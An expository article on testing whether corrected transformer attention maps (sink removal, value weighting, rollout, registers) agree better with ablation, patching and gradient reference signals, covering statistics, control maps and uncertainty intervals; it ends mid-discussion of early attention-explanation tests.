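# Testing corrected attention maps against ablation, patching and gradients

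## What is an attention map, and what does correcting it change?

An attention map is a table of numbers from inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or small square patches of an image, and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). In every layer, several attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to the input tokens, and these weights sum to 1. The map shows the weights for a single head or averaged over several, with one row per query token (the one receiving information) and one column per key token (the one supplying it). Researchers and engineers commonly read these maps as a record of what the model relied on, such as which region of a photograph led to the label "dog".

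Attention maps take little compute to obtain, but they often look odd. Most of the attention may go to the first token of a text, or to a few patches of blank wall in an image. Researchers have proposed many corrections, and a corrected map usually looks better than the raw one. Checking whether it is also closer to what the model uses requires measurements on the model itself.

### Attention as a weighted sum

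A head multiplies each token's vector $x$ by three matrices learned in training, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with the key of each token $j$, divides by the square root of the key's dimension $d$, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_n \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}$$

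The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from query token $i$ to key token $j$, and these weights are all that the map contains. The head goes on to add up the value vectors in proportion to the weights, and an output matrix carries the sum back into the main stream of the model. Since both steps are linear, their order does not matter. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this to write the head's output as a plain sum over tokens:

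$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the projected value vector, which is what token $j$ contributes through the head before the attention weight scales it. Suppose a query token puts 0.7 of its attention on token A, 0.2 on B and 0.1 on C, and their projected value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 3. The weighted vectors that enter the sum then have lengths 0.07, 0.4 and 0.3, so the shortest is token A's, even though A gets the most attention. Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, an early language model, where the separator token that closes a passage gets large weights but has short projected value vectors.

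Direction matters as well as length. If the vectors from B and C point in opposite directions, they largely cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each weighted vector points along the head's total output:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the vector and its alignment with the output. The values in a row sum to one, as attention weights do, but a value is negative if the token's vector points against the output. Attention weights are never negative.

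Even this fuller account covers only the head's own output. The layer adds up the outputs of all its heads, and later layers transform the sum further. Because softmax normalises each head separately, a head with a tiny output has a map as bright as one that dominates the layer. A token can therefore contribute a lot to one head's output without affecting the model's answer.

### The main artefacts

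The best-known artefact is the attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever the input. In language models it is usually the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models this token often has the highest weight in 98% of heads. The common explanation is that the softmax makes the weights add up to one even when no token is relevant to a head, so the model learns to put the surplus on a token where it does little harm. An experiment in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation. When the researchers gave the models an extra key and held its value vector at zero, the sink moved from the first token to that key.

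A token that passes on little can still be indispensable. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink". In its experiments, language models that discarded old tokens to process long texts recovered their performance when they kept the first four tokens. Keeping only one or two did not fully restore it.

Su and colleagues define a sink as a mismatch between heavy attention and slight content, which makes uselessness part of the definition. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, leave uselessness out with good reason, because they find two mechanisms that produce the same bright vertical stripe. In one, the sink's value vector is close to zero and the head in effect does nothing. In the other, the vector has ordinary length and the head broadcasts shared information to many tokens. The attention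 weights alone cannot distinguish the two, so a definition that presumes the first would assume what should be tested. Sinks also have different origins. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, trace them to three interacting components, but architectures that lack any one of the three still develop sinks.

Image models have a related artefact. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that about 2% of patch tokens in DINOv2, a large vision transformer, have vectors roughly ten times longer than the rest. These high-norm patches sit mostly in uniform background, where a patch repeats its neighbours, and they appear as bright specks in the attention map. A simple classifier given only one such token recovers its position in the image less often than one given an ordinary token (22.8% against 41.7%),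 but it identifies the type of aircraft in the picture far more often (79.1% against 17.1%). Darcet and colleagues infer that the model reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. If so, a bright speck on a patch of sky is not just noise, because the model is attending to information about the whole image stored in that patch's token.

A third difficulty, which the map doesn't show, is that each layer mixes the tokens' vectors. By the middle of the network, the vector at the position of the word "bank" also contains information from its neighbours. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, argue that this mixing makes raw weights unreliable as explanations in terms of input tokens. According to *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), a token's own input is always the largest contributor to its vector in the first three layers,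 and strong mixing begins after that. *On Identifiability in Transformers* also reports that one can often still recover which token a vector started from, even where other tokens contribute more. The column labels of a deep layer's map therefore still identify input tokens, but only loosely.

### Corrections to the read-out and corrections to the model

A read-out correction recomputes or reweights the map and leaves the model's computation untouched. The simplest one deletes the sink's column and rescales the remaining weights in each row so that they again add up to one. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive an identity that shows what this loses. If the sink's value vector is practically zero, then

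$$o_i = (1-\alpha_{i,\text{sink}})\sum_{j\neq \text{sink}} \hat\alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j$$

where $\hat\alpha_{ij}$ are the rescaled weights. The rescaled map keeps the proportions among the other tokens and discards the factor in front, which sets how strongly the head acts at all. Take two query tokens, one with 0.95 of its attention on the sink and the other with 0.10, which split the remainder in the same proportions. After the correction their rows are identical, although the head scales its output by 0.05 for the first and by 0.90 for the second. And if the sink is a broadcasting one, the identity fails, because the correction has deleted a real contribution.

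Other read-out corrections add information. Weighting by value vectors replaces $\alpha_{ij}$ with the length of $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, or with the signed contribution of Cunningham and Muça Cirone. Tracing methods account for the mixing across layers. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout and attention flow chain the maps of successive layers together to estimate how much attention reaches each input token. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) chains a quantity that also includes each layer's normalisation step and residual connection (the path by which a token's vector bypasses the attention heads).

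A plain mean over heads counts an idle head as much as an active one, and weighting the heads addresses this. One possible weight is the factor $1-\alpha_{i,\text{sink}}$ averaged over many tokens, which Fu and colleagues use to score a head's importance. Another is the effect of switching the head off, though *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that this effect depends heavily on where in the code one switches it off.

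A model-changing correction edits or retrains the model so that it produces a different map. Some of these corrections edit the keys. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) does this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In these models, a sink among the image tokens has a key that points in the same direction as the key of the text's own sink. The edit sets that image key's component along the shared direction to the median across all image keys, and leaves queries and values unchanged. It is meant to clean up the map without changing the answers, and Zhang and colleagues report that it did so for most of the models they tried. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) describes key edits along the same direction that are instead meant to improve the answers.

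Register tokens change the model itself. They are extra tokens with learned starting values that Darcet and colleagues add to a vision transformer's input and discard at its output. They give the model somewhere other than the background patches to store global information. Models have to learn to use them, and Darcet and colleagues trained theirs with the registers in place. Attention supervision is also applied during training. *CAMAL* (2026) uses segmentation masks, which outline the relevant object, to push the model's attention towards that object.

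The two kinds of correction need different comparisons. A read-out correction leaves the model unchanged, so the raw and corrected maps can be tested against the same set of measurements. A model-changing correction produces a second model, which may work differently from the original. The second model's map could describe that model perfectly and still describe the original poorly.

### Faithful and plausible

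*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes the plausibility of an explanation, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A faithful attention map accurately shows what drives the output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, people would find a map that highlights the hull more convincing, but the faithful map highlights the water.

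Overlap with the object a person would point to therefore measures plausibility. *CAMAL* scores agreement with the mask separately from faithfulness, which the researchers test by removing or inserting pixels in order of attention and recording the model's confidence. When Zhang and colleagues forced the attention freed from the sinks onto the image, attention on the queried object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not change.

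A tidy attention map is no better as evidence of what a model depends on. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, find that registers clean up the maps of large vision transformers while much of the information behind the final representation bypasses the patches shown in the map. In *LLMs Explain't* (2026), a language model's attention maps still looked linguistically structured after the experimenters had shuffled the token embeddings. A stable map can also be uninformative. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examines a fake-speech detector whose attention runs over the thirteen layers of an underlying speech model. On one kind of attack, removing the layers with more attention tended to hurt performance more (rank correlation 0.62). On the other kind, the map was just as stable and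 sharply defined but did not indicate which layers the detector depended on. Thirteen layers make a small sample, but the contrast is enough to show that a sharp, repeatable map does not prove that a model depends on what the map highlights.

### Reference signals

Judging faithfulness requires measuring what the model uses. Ablation removes a token's or a component's contribution and records the change in output, and its variants differ in what they insert instead. Zero ablation inserts zeros, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out is arbitrary, since nothing makes zero a neutral state for the model. Mean ablation inserts the component's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation inserts its value on another input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours resampling as probably the most principled, because it inserts only values that the model really produces. However,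 *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the inputs. If a sink's vector is nearly the same on every input, mean ablation would leave it almost unchanged, whereas zero ablation would remove it.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from a run on a different input, and measures how the output changes. Resample ablation is one form of it. The results depend on the pair of inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Patching between them reveals the components that respond to which leader the prompt is about, but misses those that respond only to the person being a political leader.

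Gradient attribution needs no replacement value. It scores an input or activation by the derivative of the output with respect to it, which measures how much a tiny change would affect the output. Its weakness is saturation, where the output has levelled off and the derivative is close to zero even for a feature that brought the output to that level. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with an S-shaped function.

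"Reference signal" is a safer name for one of these measurements than "ground truth", which papers often use, because no one can observe the model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions. These proxies can contradict one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three common criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Two of the three are sufficiency, the change in output when only the top-ranked tokens are kept, and comprehensiveness, the change when those tokens are removed.

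An invented example shows how this happens. A model rates the review "superb, not bad" as positive with probability 0.95. One explanation picks out "superb" and another picks out "not". On its own, "superb" still scores 0.95, while "not" scores 0.50, so sufficiency favours "superb". But deleting "superb" leaves "not bad", which scores 0.80, while deleting "not" leaves "superb, bad", which scores 0.55, so comprehensiveness favours "not". Both measurements are correct, but sufficiency tests whether a word is enough for the prediction and comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on it.

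A reference signal may also measure more than the map does. Deleting a word from the input removes every path from that word to the output, through all heads and layers. The map of one head in a late layer covers a single step of one such path, between positions that already contain information from other positions. The two can therefore match poorly even when the map describes its own head correctly.

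## How is a corrected map compared with the raw one?

The comparison tests whether the corrected map or the raw one agrees better with a reference signal. The experimenter states the claim, puts the maps and the reference into the same unit, and chooses a rule for aggregating the maps. The experimenter then scores both maps against the same reference on the same inputs and reports the difference between the scores with an uncertainty interval. Most of these steps require a choice, and some of the choices can reverse the result.

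### Claim, unit and aggregation rule

The claim that value weighting makes a map more faithful can be tested only if it specifies the model, the inputs, the output and the method of removal. For example, the claim could be that, on questions about news articles, weighting by value vectors brings the map's ranking of the article's words closer to their ranking by how much the answer's log-probability falls when each word is masked. The experimenter also has to decide beforehand whether the sign of an effect counts, because removing a word sometimes makes an answer more likely. Raw attention weights are never negative, so they can match only the size of such an effect.

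The claim must also be about causes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traces a language model's answer back to sentences in its prompt. It distinguishes contributive attribution (which sentences led the model to a statement) from corroborative attribution (which sentences support it). If a model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly, that sentence contributed to the answer without supporting it. Ablation tests only contributive claims. A correction that shifts attention towards the passage with the right answer may therefore improve citations while making the map a less accurate record of what the model used.

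The map and the reference it is compared with rarely start out in the same units. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 maps, and on a text of 500 tokens each map is a table with 250,000 cells. Removing the tokens one at a time gives 500 numbers, and switching off the heads one at a time gives 1,024. Neither method gives a value for an individual cell. The experimenter can sum the maps into one score per token or per head, or use a finer reference such as attention blocking, which can cut the link between two tokens in a single head. Summing takes less compute, but the result then applies only to the summed map, not to any one head's map.

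Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give an explicit rule for summing. Let $s$ be a source, which can be a token, a word or a sentence, and let $Y$ be the answer. For each head $h$, they add up the attention on the source's tokens and average over the answer's tokens. They then combine the heads with a weight $\theta_h$ for each:

$$A_h(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i\in Y}\sum_{j\in s}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}, \qquad \text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s)$$

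Attention heads can be averaged with equal weights $\theta_h$ or with weights learned from ablations. The choice matters, since averaged attention worked well for some models and badly for others in the *ContextCite* experiments. If the raw map gets a plain average and the corrected map gets learned weights, the head weights alone could explain any improvement, so both maps need the same weighting rule.

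The rule must specify whether to sum or average over a source's tokens, because summing favours long sentences and averaging does not. With value vectors, it must also specify whether to take the length of the sum or the sum of the lengths, which can differ because vectors can cancel. The comparison must also specify how to remove a sentence. *ContextCite* deletes the sentence's tokens from the prompt, which moves the later tokens forward. The 2025 paper hides the sentence's tokens with an attention mask in every layer and head, so the other tokens keep their positions.

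### Four statistics

Spearman correlation compares two rankings. If $d_j$ is the difference between token $j$'s rank in the map and its rank in the reference, and there are $n$ tokens without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The formula ignores the size of the effects and weights every token equally, so the order of hundreds of irrelevant tokens can affect the result more than the order of the few that matter. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares ablation effects with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The correlation was lower when every token was included, and the researchers suspect this was due to noise among the many low-scoring tokens.

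One way to avoid this is to compute the correlation over a selected set of features, as *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) does. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) argues instead for Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves and changes little when two tokens with nearly equal scores swap ranks. This is reasonable for maps without extreme values, but in a map with an attention sink, the sink can determine the correlation almost alone.

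Top-k overlap is the share of the map's $k$ highest-scoring tokens that are also among the reference's top $k$. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) calls it feature agreement and defines a stricter rank agreement, which counts a token only if it has the same rank in both lists. Plain overlap does not measure the order within the top $k$ or anything below it. It can also jump when two tokens near the cut-off have almost equal scores.

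Top-k drop does not use the reference ranking. The experimenter removes the map's $k$ highest-scoring tokens together and records the fall in the answer's log-probability, which gives one point on a deletion curve. Removing each token in turn finds the largest possible drop for $k=1$, but these single-token results are not enough to find the best set for larger $k$. For example, if either of two words is enough for the answer, removing one barely changes the log-probability, while removing both lowers it sharply. The statistic also gives no information about tokens outside the top $k$.

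The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole map. Researchers first used it to trace predictions to training examples, and *ContextCite* adapted it to prompts. The experimenter draws random subsets of tokens, keeps only those tokens and records the probability of the original answer. The map's prediction for each subset is the sum of its scores for the kept tokens, and the LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the recorded probabilities. Because the predictions are sums, the LDS depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, for instance on whether one token's score exceeds the sum of two others.

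A sum of individual scores cannot express joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where training succeeds only if it includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group should get the same score, 1/4, so the prediction for every pair of groups is 1/2. But four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. Because the predictions are constant, the LDS is undefined, even though the scores are exactly right. In one of the paper's retraining experiments, a nonlinear model's direct predictions had a correlation of 0.738 with the outcomes, compared with 0.386 for sums of the individual scores derived from that model. A low LDS may therefore reflect interactions between tokens that individual scores cannot capture. Like Spearman correlation, the LDS also ignores the absolute size of effects, so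 doubling every prediction does not change it.

### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose one row of an attention map covers a sink s and three ordinary tokens a, b and c. The correction multiplies each weight by the length of the token's projected value vector. The reference is the drop in the answer's log-probability under zero ablation. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Raw weight | Value length | Corrected score | Zero-ablation effect |
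|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 3.0 |
| a | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| c | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The reference order is s, b, a, c. The raw map's order, s, a, b, c, swaps only a and b, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and Spearman is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. The corrected map's order, b, a, s, c, ranks b above a as the reference does but puts the sink, s, third. Its squared differences add up to 6 and Spearman falls to 0.4, so on this evidence the correction made the map worse.

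Leaving s out of the scoring reverses the result. The corrected map then ranks a, b and c exactly as the reference does and scores 1.0, while the raw map still has a and b swapped and scores 0.5. The result also reverses if s stays in but the experimenter measures its effect with mean ablation. Suppose that effect is then only 0.05 and the other three effects stay the same. The reference now ranks s last. The raw map ranks it first, so its score drops to −0.4, while the corrected map's score rises to 0.8.

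The other statistics follow the same pattern. The next table adds the top-1 drop and the LDS, assuming that removal effects are additive and that the LDS uses every subset of the scored tokens. The last column gives the LDS of a uniform map, in which all tokens have the same score.

| Reference | Spearman, raw / corrected | Top-1 drop, raw / corrected | LDS, raw / corrected | LDS, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
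| Zero ablation, s scored | 0.8 / 0.4 | 3.0 / 0.9 | 0.96 / 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Zero ablation, s left out | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 0.85 / 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Mean ablation of s, s scored | −0.4 / 0.8 | 0.05 / 0.9 | 0.51 / 0.96 | 0.81 |

The comparison depends even more on the sink under Pearson correlation. With zero ablation and s included, the correlation is 0.97 for the raw map and −0.23 for the corrected one, almost entirely because of one token.

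The result of the comparison can therefore depend on whether the sink, s, is scored and how it is ablated, even though neither map has changed. The model depends on what s supplies, but s supplies nearly the same thing on every input. Someone who wants to know which words of this input led to this answer has good reason to use mean ablation or leave the sink out, while someone studying what keeps the model working needs the zero-ablation effect. Reporting the result both with and without the sink is safest, in case the sink is a broadcasting one.

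Real models can show much larger gaps than the one between 3.0 and 0.05. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) altered a few extremely large values in the hidden vectors at one layer. These values typically sit on the tokens that draw the most attention. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Setting the values to zero raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 5.13 to 8,976.89, while setting them to their mean left it at 5.13. For Phi-4, even zeroing barely changed perplexity (6.08 against 6.23). These interventions changed individual values rather than whole tokens, but they show that the importance of choosing between zero and the mean can vary enormously between models.

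A unit's average activation helps predict whether mean ablation and zero ablation will give similar results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two on units involved in grammar. In five model families, the performance drops from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. Activations in these models mostly average close to zero, so replacing them with the mean is nearly the same as replacing them with zero. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

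Replacement values can change the ranking of ordinary features too. A linear model multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, whereas adding random noise to it changes the output in proportion to $w_i$ alone. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that even for such a model, the best attribution methods depend on the replacement. They include the gradient multiplied by the input when the replacement is zero, and the plain gradient when it is uniform noise.

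### Dropping the sink and rescaling

Deleting the sink and rescaling divides every remaining weight in a row by the same number, $1-\alpha_s$, hence

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_s} > \frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_s} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \alpha_j > \alpha_k$$

In the example, the correction raises a, b and c from 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Their order stays the same, so Spearman, top-k overlap and top-k drop over these three tokens don't change. The LDS doesn't change either, because every sum grows by the same factor.

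A careless comparison can still show a large gain. If the experimenter scores the raw map on all four tokens, with mean ablation of s, but scores the rescaled map on only the other three, Spearman rises from −0.4 to 0.5 even though both maps rank those three tokens in the same order. Dropping the sink from the raw map before scoring it removes this false gain, so the raw map with only the sink dropped is an essential control for every more elaborate correction. In the example, value weighting scores 1.0, compared with 0.5 for this control.

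Rescaling can change the order of tokens when several heads are averaged. Suppose head 1 puts 0.90 on the sink, 0.08 on a and 0.02 on b, while head 2 puts 0.10 on the sink, 0.30 on a and 0.60 on b. Averaging the raw weights gives 0.19 for a and 0.31 for b. If each head is rescaled first, the averages are 0.57 for a and 0.43 for b, because head 1, which puts only 0.10 of its weight outside the sink, now counts as much as head 2. The change comes from reweighting the heads, not from new information about a and b, and whether it brings the map closer to the reference has to be tested.

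The common factor also matters when the rescaling happens inside the model. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of lowering one dominant token's share from 0.85 to one sixth, which multiplies every other weight by 5.6. This doesn't change the order of the other tokens, but in a running model it pushes the weights far outside their usual range.

### Control maps

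A corrected map should also beat maps that contain no information about what the model did with this particular input.

The uniform map gives every token the same score, so it doesn't rank them and its Spearman correlation is undefined. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* records such cases as undefined instead of as zero. The uniform map's LDS can still be high. In the example it is 0.81 or 0.88, higher than that of one of the two real maps in every row. This happens because keeping more tokens makes the answer more likely, and the uniform map's prediction is the number of tokens kept. An LDS of 0.8 may therefore reflect only subset size. Drawing subsets of equal size removes this advantage.

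When the units are sentences, the uniform map ranks longer ones higher because they receive more attention in total. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) uses this baseline for regions of a text. One region's expected share of attention depended only on the regions' lengths, and was about 0.036 on one dataset and 0.048 on another.

A position-only map scores each token only by its position. *Found in the Middle* (2024) models the attention a document receives in a long prompt as the sum of its relevance and a position bias. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) describes ranking methods that estimate this bias by running the prompt again with the documents in place but "N/A" as the question, then subtract the resulting attention from the original scores. But the "N/A" map still reflects the documents' wording,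 so averaging the attention at each position over many unrelated inputs gives a cleaner control for position.

This control is demanding because a fixed adjustment can account for most of a correction's benefit. In a task where a model must pick the right image from several, *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) reports 42.36% accuracy when it reads the choice directly from the attention weights, 64.38% after applying a static attention prior and 71.06% with the full method. The static prior therefore supplies 22 of the 29 points gained, although these figures measure accuracy, not agreement with ablation. Methods can also add positional preferences of their own, which *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) finds in attribution methods even when the model had no positional signal to learn.

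The first token is worth checking separately in each model. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) tests five models and finds that the first prompt token has the highest attribution score in 0.1% to 37.4% of responses, depending on the model. Including or excluding that token from scoring would hardly affect the result for the model with the lowest rate, but could decide it for the model with the highest. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) excludes special tokens from its single-token ablations and includes a random baseline.

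Random maps show what score to expect by chance. For top-k overlap, this can be calculated directly. If 5 of 20 tokens are selected, a random choice matches a quarter of the reference's top five on average. For other scores, the chance level has to be measured. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, study models that use ultrasound video to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out per beat. They thresholded and scored random maps in the same way as the real ones. Chance overlap with the heart's left ventricle was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the image. A comparable control for text is to shuffle the raw map's weights among the tokens, which keeps the distribution of the weights but randomizes their placement.

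Han and Kim also controlled for the disturbance that any replacement causes, by subtracting the effect of replacing an equally large region elsewhere. Two models whose maps overlapped the ventricle at 3.55 and 4.20 times chance differed far more in how much they relied on it. Replacing the ventricle moved the first model's prediction twice as much as replacing the control region, and the second model's six times as much. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in only two of the 32 video frames, the first model's prediction moved no more than for the control region, presumably because the other 30 frames gave it enough information. A token could likewise look unimportant under ablation if its information appears elsewhere in the text.

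### The paired difference and its interval

Each input yields one score for the raw map and one for the corrected map, and the result to report is the average difference between them. Suppose three inputs give Spearman values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the raw map and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for the corrected one. If the two maps were averaged separately, their spreads would overlap heavily, even though the correction raised the score by exactly 0.1 on every input. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues for the same paired comparison when language models answer the same questions, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the paired differences with their standard errors. If an input's score is undefined for one map, that input has to be left out of both averages.

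A bootstrap provides the interval. The experimenter draws a new set of inputs from the old one, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average difference. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each draw takes whole inputs because, as *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) explains, several interventions on one input give related results, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. For the same reason, ten questions about one article are drawn as a group. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses 10,000 such draws to compare attribution methods and applies the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many comparisons. Anyone who tries a dozen map corrections and reports the best one needs a similar adjustment.

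Noise in the reference shrinks the measured difference between the corrected and raw maps. Resample ablation is noisy because its result depends on which replacement the experimenter draws, whereas removing a token with a fixed mask gives the same result every time. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, derive a formula for this effect in retraining experiments, and it also applies here. If $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true effects, and the experimenter averages $R$ draws, the expected Pearson correlation is the true one divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. With $\lambda=1$, a true difference of 0.10 between the two maps' correlations appears as 0.07 with a single draw and 0.09 with four. The experimenter can measure the noise by repeating the ablation with fresh random draws.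 Han and Kim did this with two independent batches and found reliabilities of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 would mean no noise.

The LDS has a further bias when there are few subsets. Vary and colleagues recall a classical result for $m$ random subsets without ties, in which $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho] = \frac{(m-2)\rho + 3\tau}{m+1}, \qquad \hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(m+1)\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{m-2}$$

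If the true values are $\rho = 0.58$ and $\tau = 0.41$, eight subsets give an average LDS of 0.52, which is 0.06 too low. The second formula removes this error, which averaging over more inputs cannot do. In one of their image-classification experiments, the corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as the ordinary one from 96.

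## What does deleting tokens measure, and when does it mislead?

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a token is to remove the token and see how the answer changes. Researchers have tested attention maps this way since at least 2019. They have found that the result depends on how they remove the token, in what order they remove several, and whether the model can still interpret the remaining input.

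### The measures

Let $p(x)$ be the probability the model gives to its original answer on input $x$. Let $x\setminus S$ be the input without the tokens in $S$, and let $R_k$ be the $k$ tokens that a map ranks highest. Leave-one-out deletion scores each token $t$ by itself, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency test the top $k$ tokens as a group:

$$\text{LOO}_t = p(x) - p(x\setminus\{t\})$$

$$\text{comp}_k = p(x) - p(x\setminus R_k), \qquad \text{suff}_k = p(x) - p(R_k)$$

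A good map has high comprehensiveness, because the answer collapses without its top tokens, and low sufficiency, because those tokens alone nearly restore the answer. Both depend on the choice of $k$. Deletion and insertion curves avoid that choice by using every $k$ from 1 to the number of tokens $N$, and their average heights are

$$\text{del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p(x\setminus R_k), \qquad \text{ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p(R_k)$$

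*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas for images, where the units are pixels and a blank or blurred image fills the gaps. A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good. Comprehensiveness averaged over all $k$ is $p(x) - \text{del}$, and average sufficiency is $p(x) - \text{ins}$, so the curves measure the same two things without the need to choose a cut-off.

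All of these group measures use only the order of the scores. A correction that lowers a sink's weight from 0.7 to 0.3 but leaves it in first place gets the same curves as the raw map. Metric-Driven Attributions searches for a high-scoring order separately for each image. In one comparison by Schinagl and colleagues, it came fourth of ten on deletion but ninth on a measure that multiplies each pixel by its score and so also depends on the sizes of the scores.

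### Deleting, masking and replacing

Deleting a token moves the later ones forward. If the attention sink is whichever token comes first, deleting it puts the second token in first place, where it can become the new sink. The measured effect of deletion may then be small, even though zero ablation of the same token has a large effect.

Masking, which hides the token from all the others, avoids this shift, but the softmax then spreads the hidden token's share over the rest. In a head with 0.95 of its attention on a sink, masking the sink multiplies every other weight by 20. The change in output then includes the effect of this surge as well as the loss of the sink's own contribution. (Papers also speak of masking when they swap a word for a special mask token, but that is a replacement.)

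Replacing a token preserves the number of tokens and their positions, but the substitute adds information of its own. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from recordings of pressure in the oesophagus. Low pressure there can be a sign of disease, so filling a region with zeros to remove evidence of disease may add it instead.

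### The first tests of attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with leave-one-out effects on ten datasets, from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries. Their main models were bidirectional LSTMs rather than transformers. These recurrent networks read a text word by word in both directions, and a single attention layer on top averaged the resulting word vectors. The model made its prediction from that average.

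For each text, they left out one word at a time, measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, and computed Kendall's correlation between these changes and the attention weights. The mean correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and the class. Even at 0.44, leaving ties aside, the two rankings put 28% of word pairs in opposite order.

They also compared attention with gradients. A word can influence the prediction $y$ through its contribution to the word vectors, and also by changing the attention weights $\alpha_s$:

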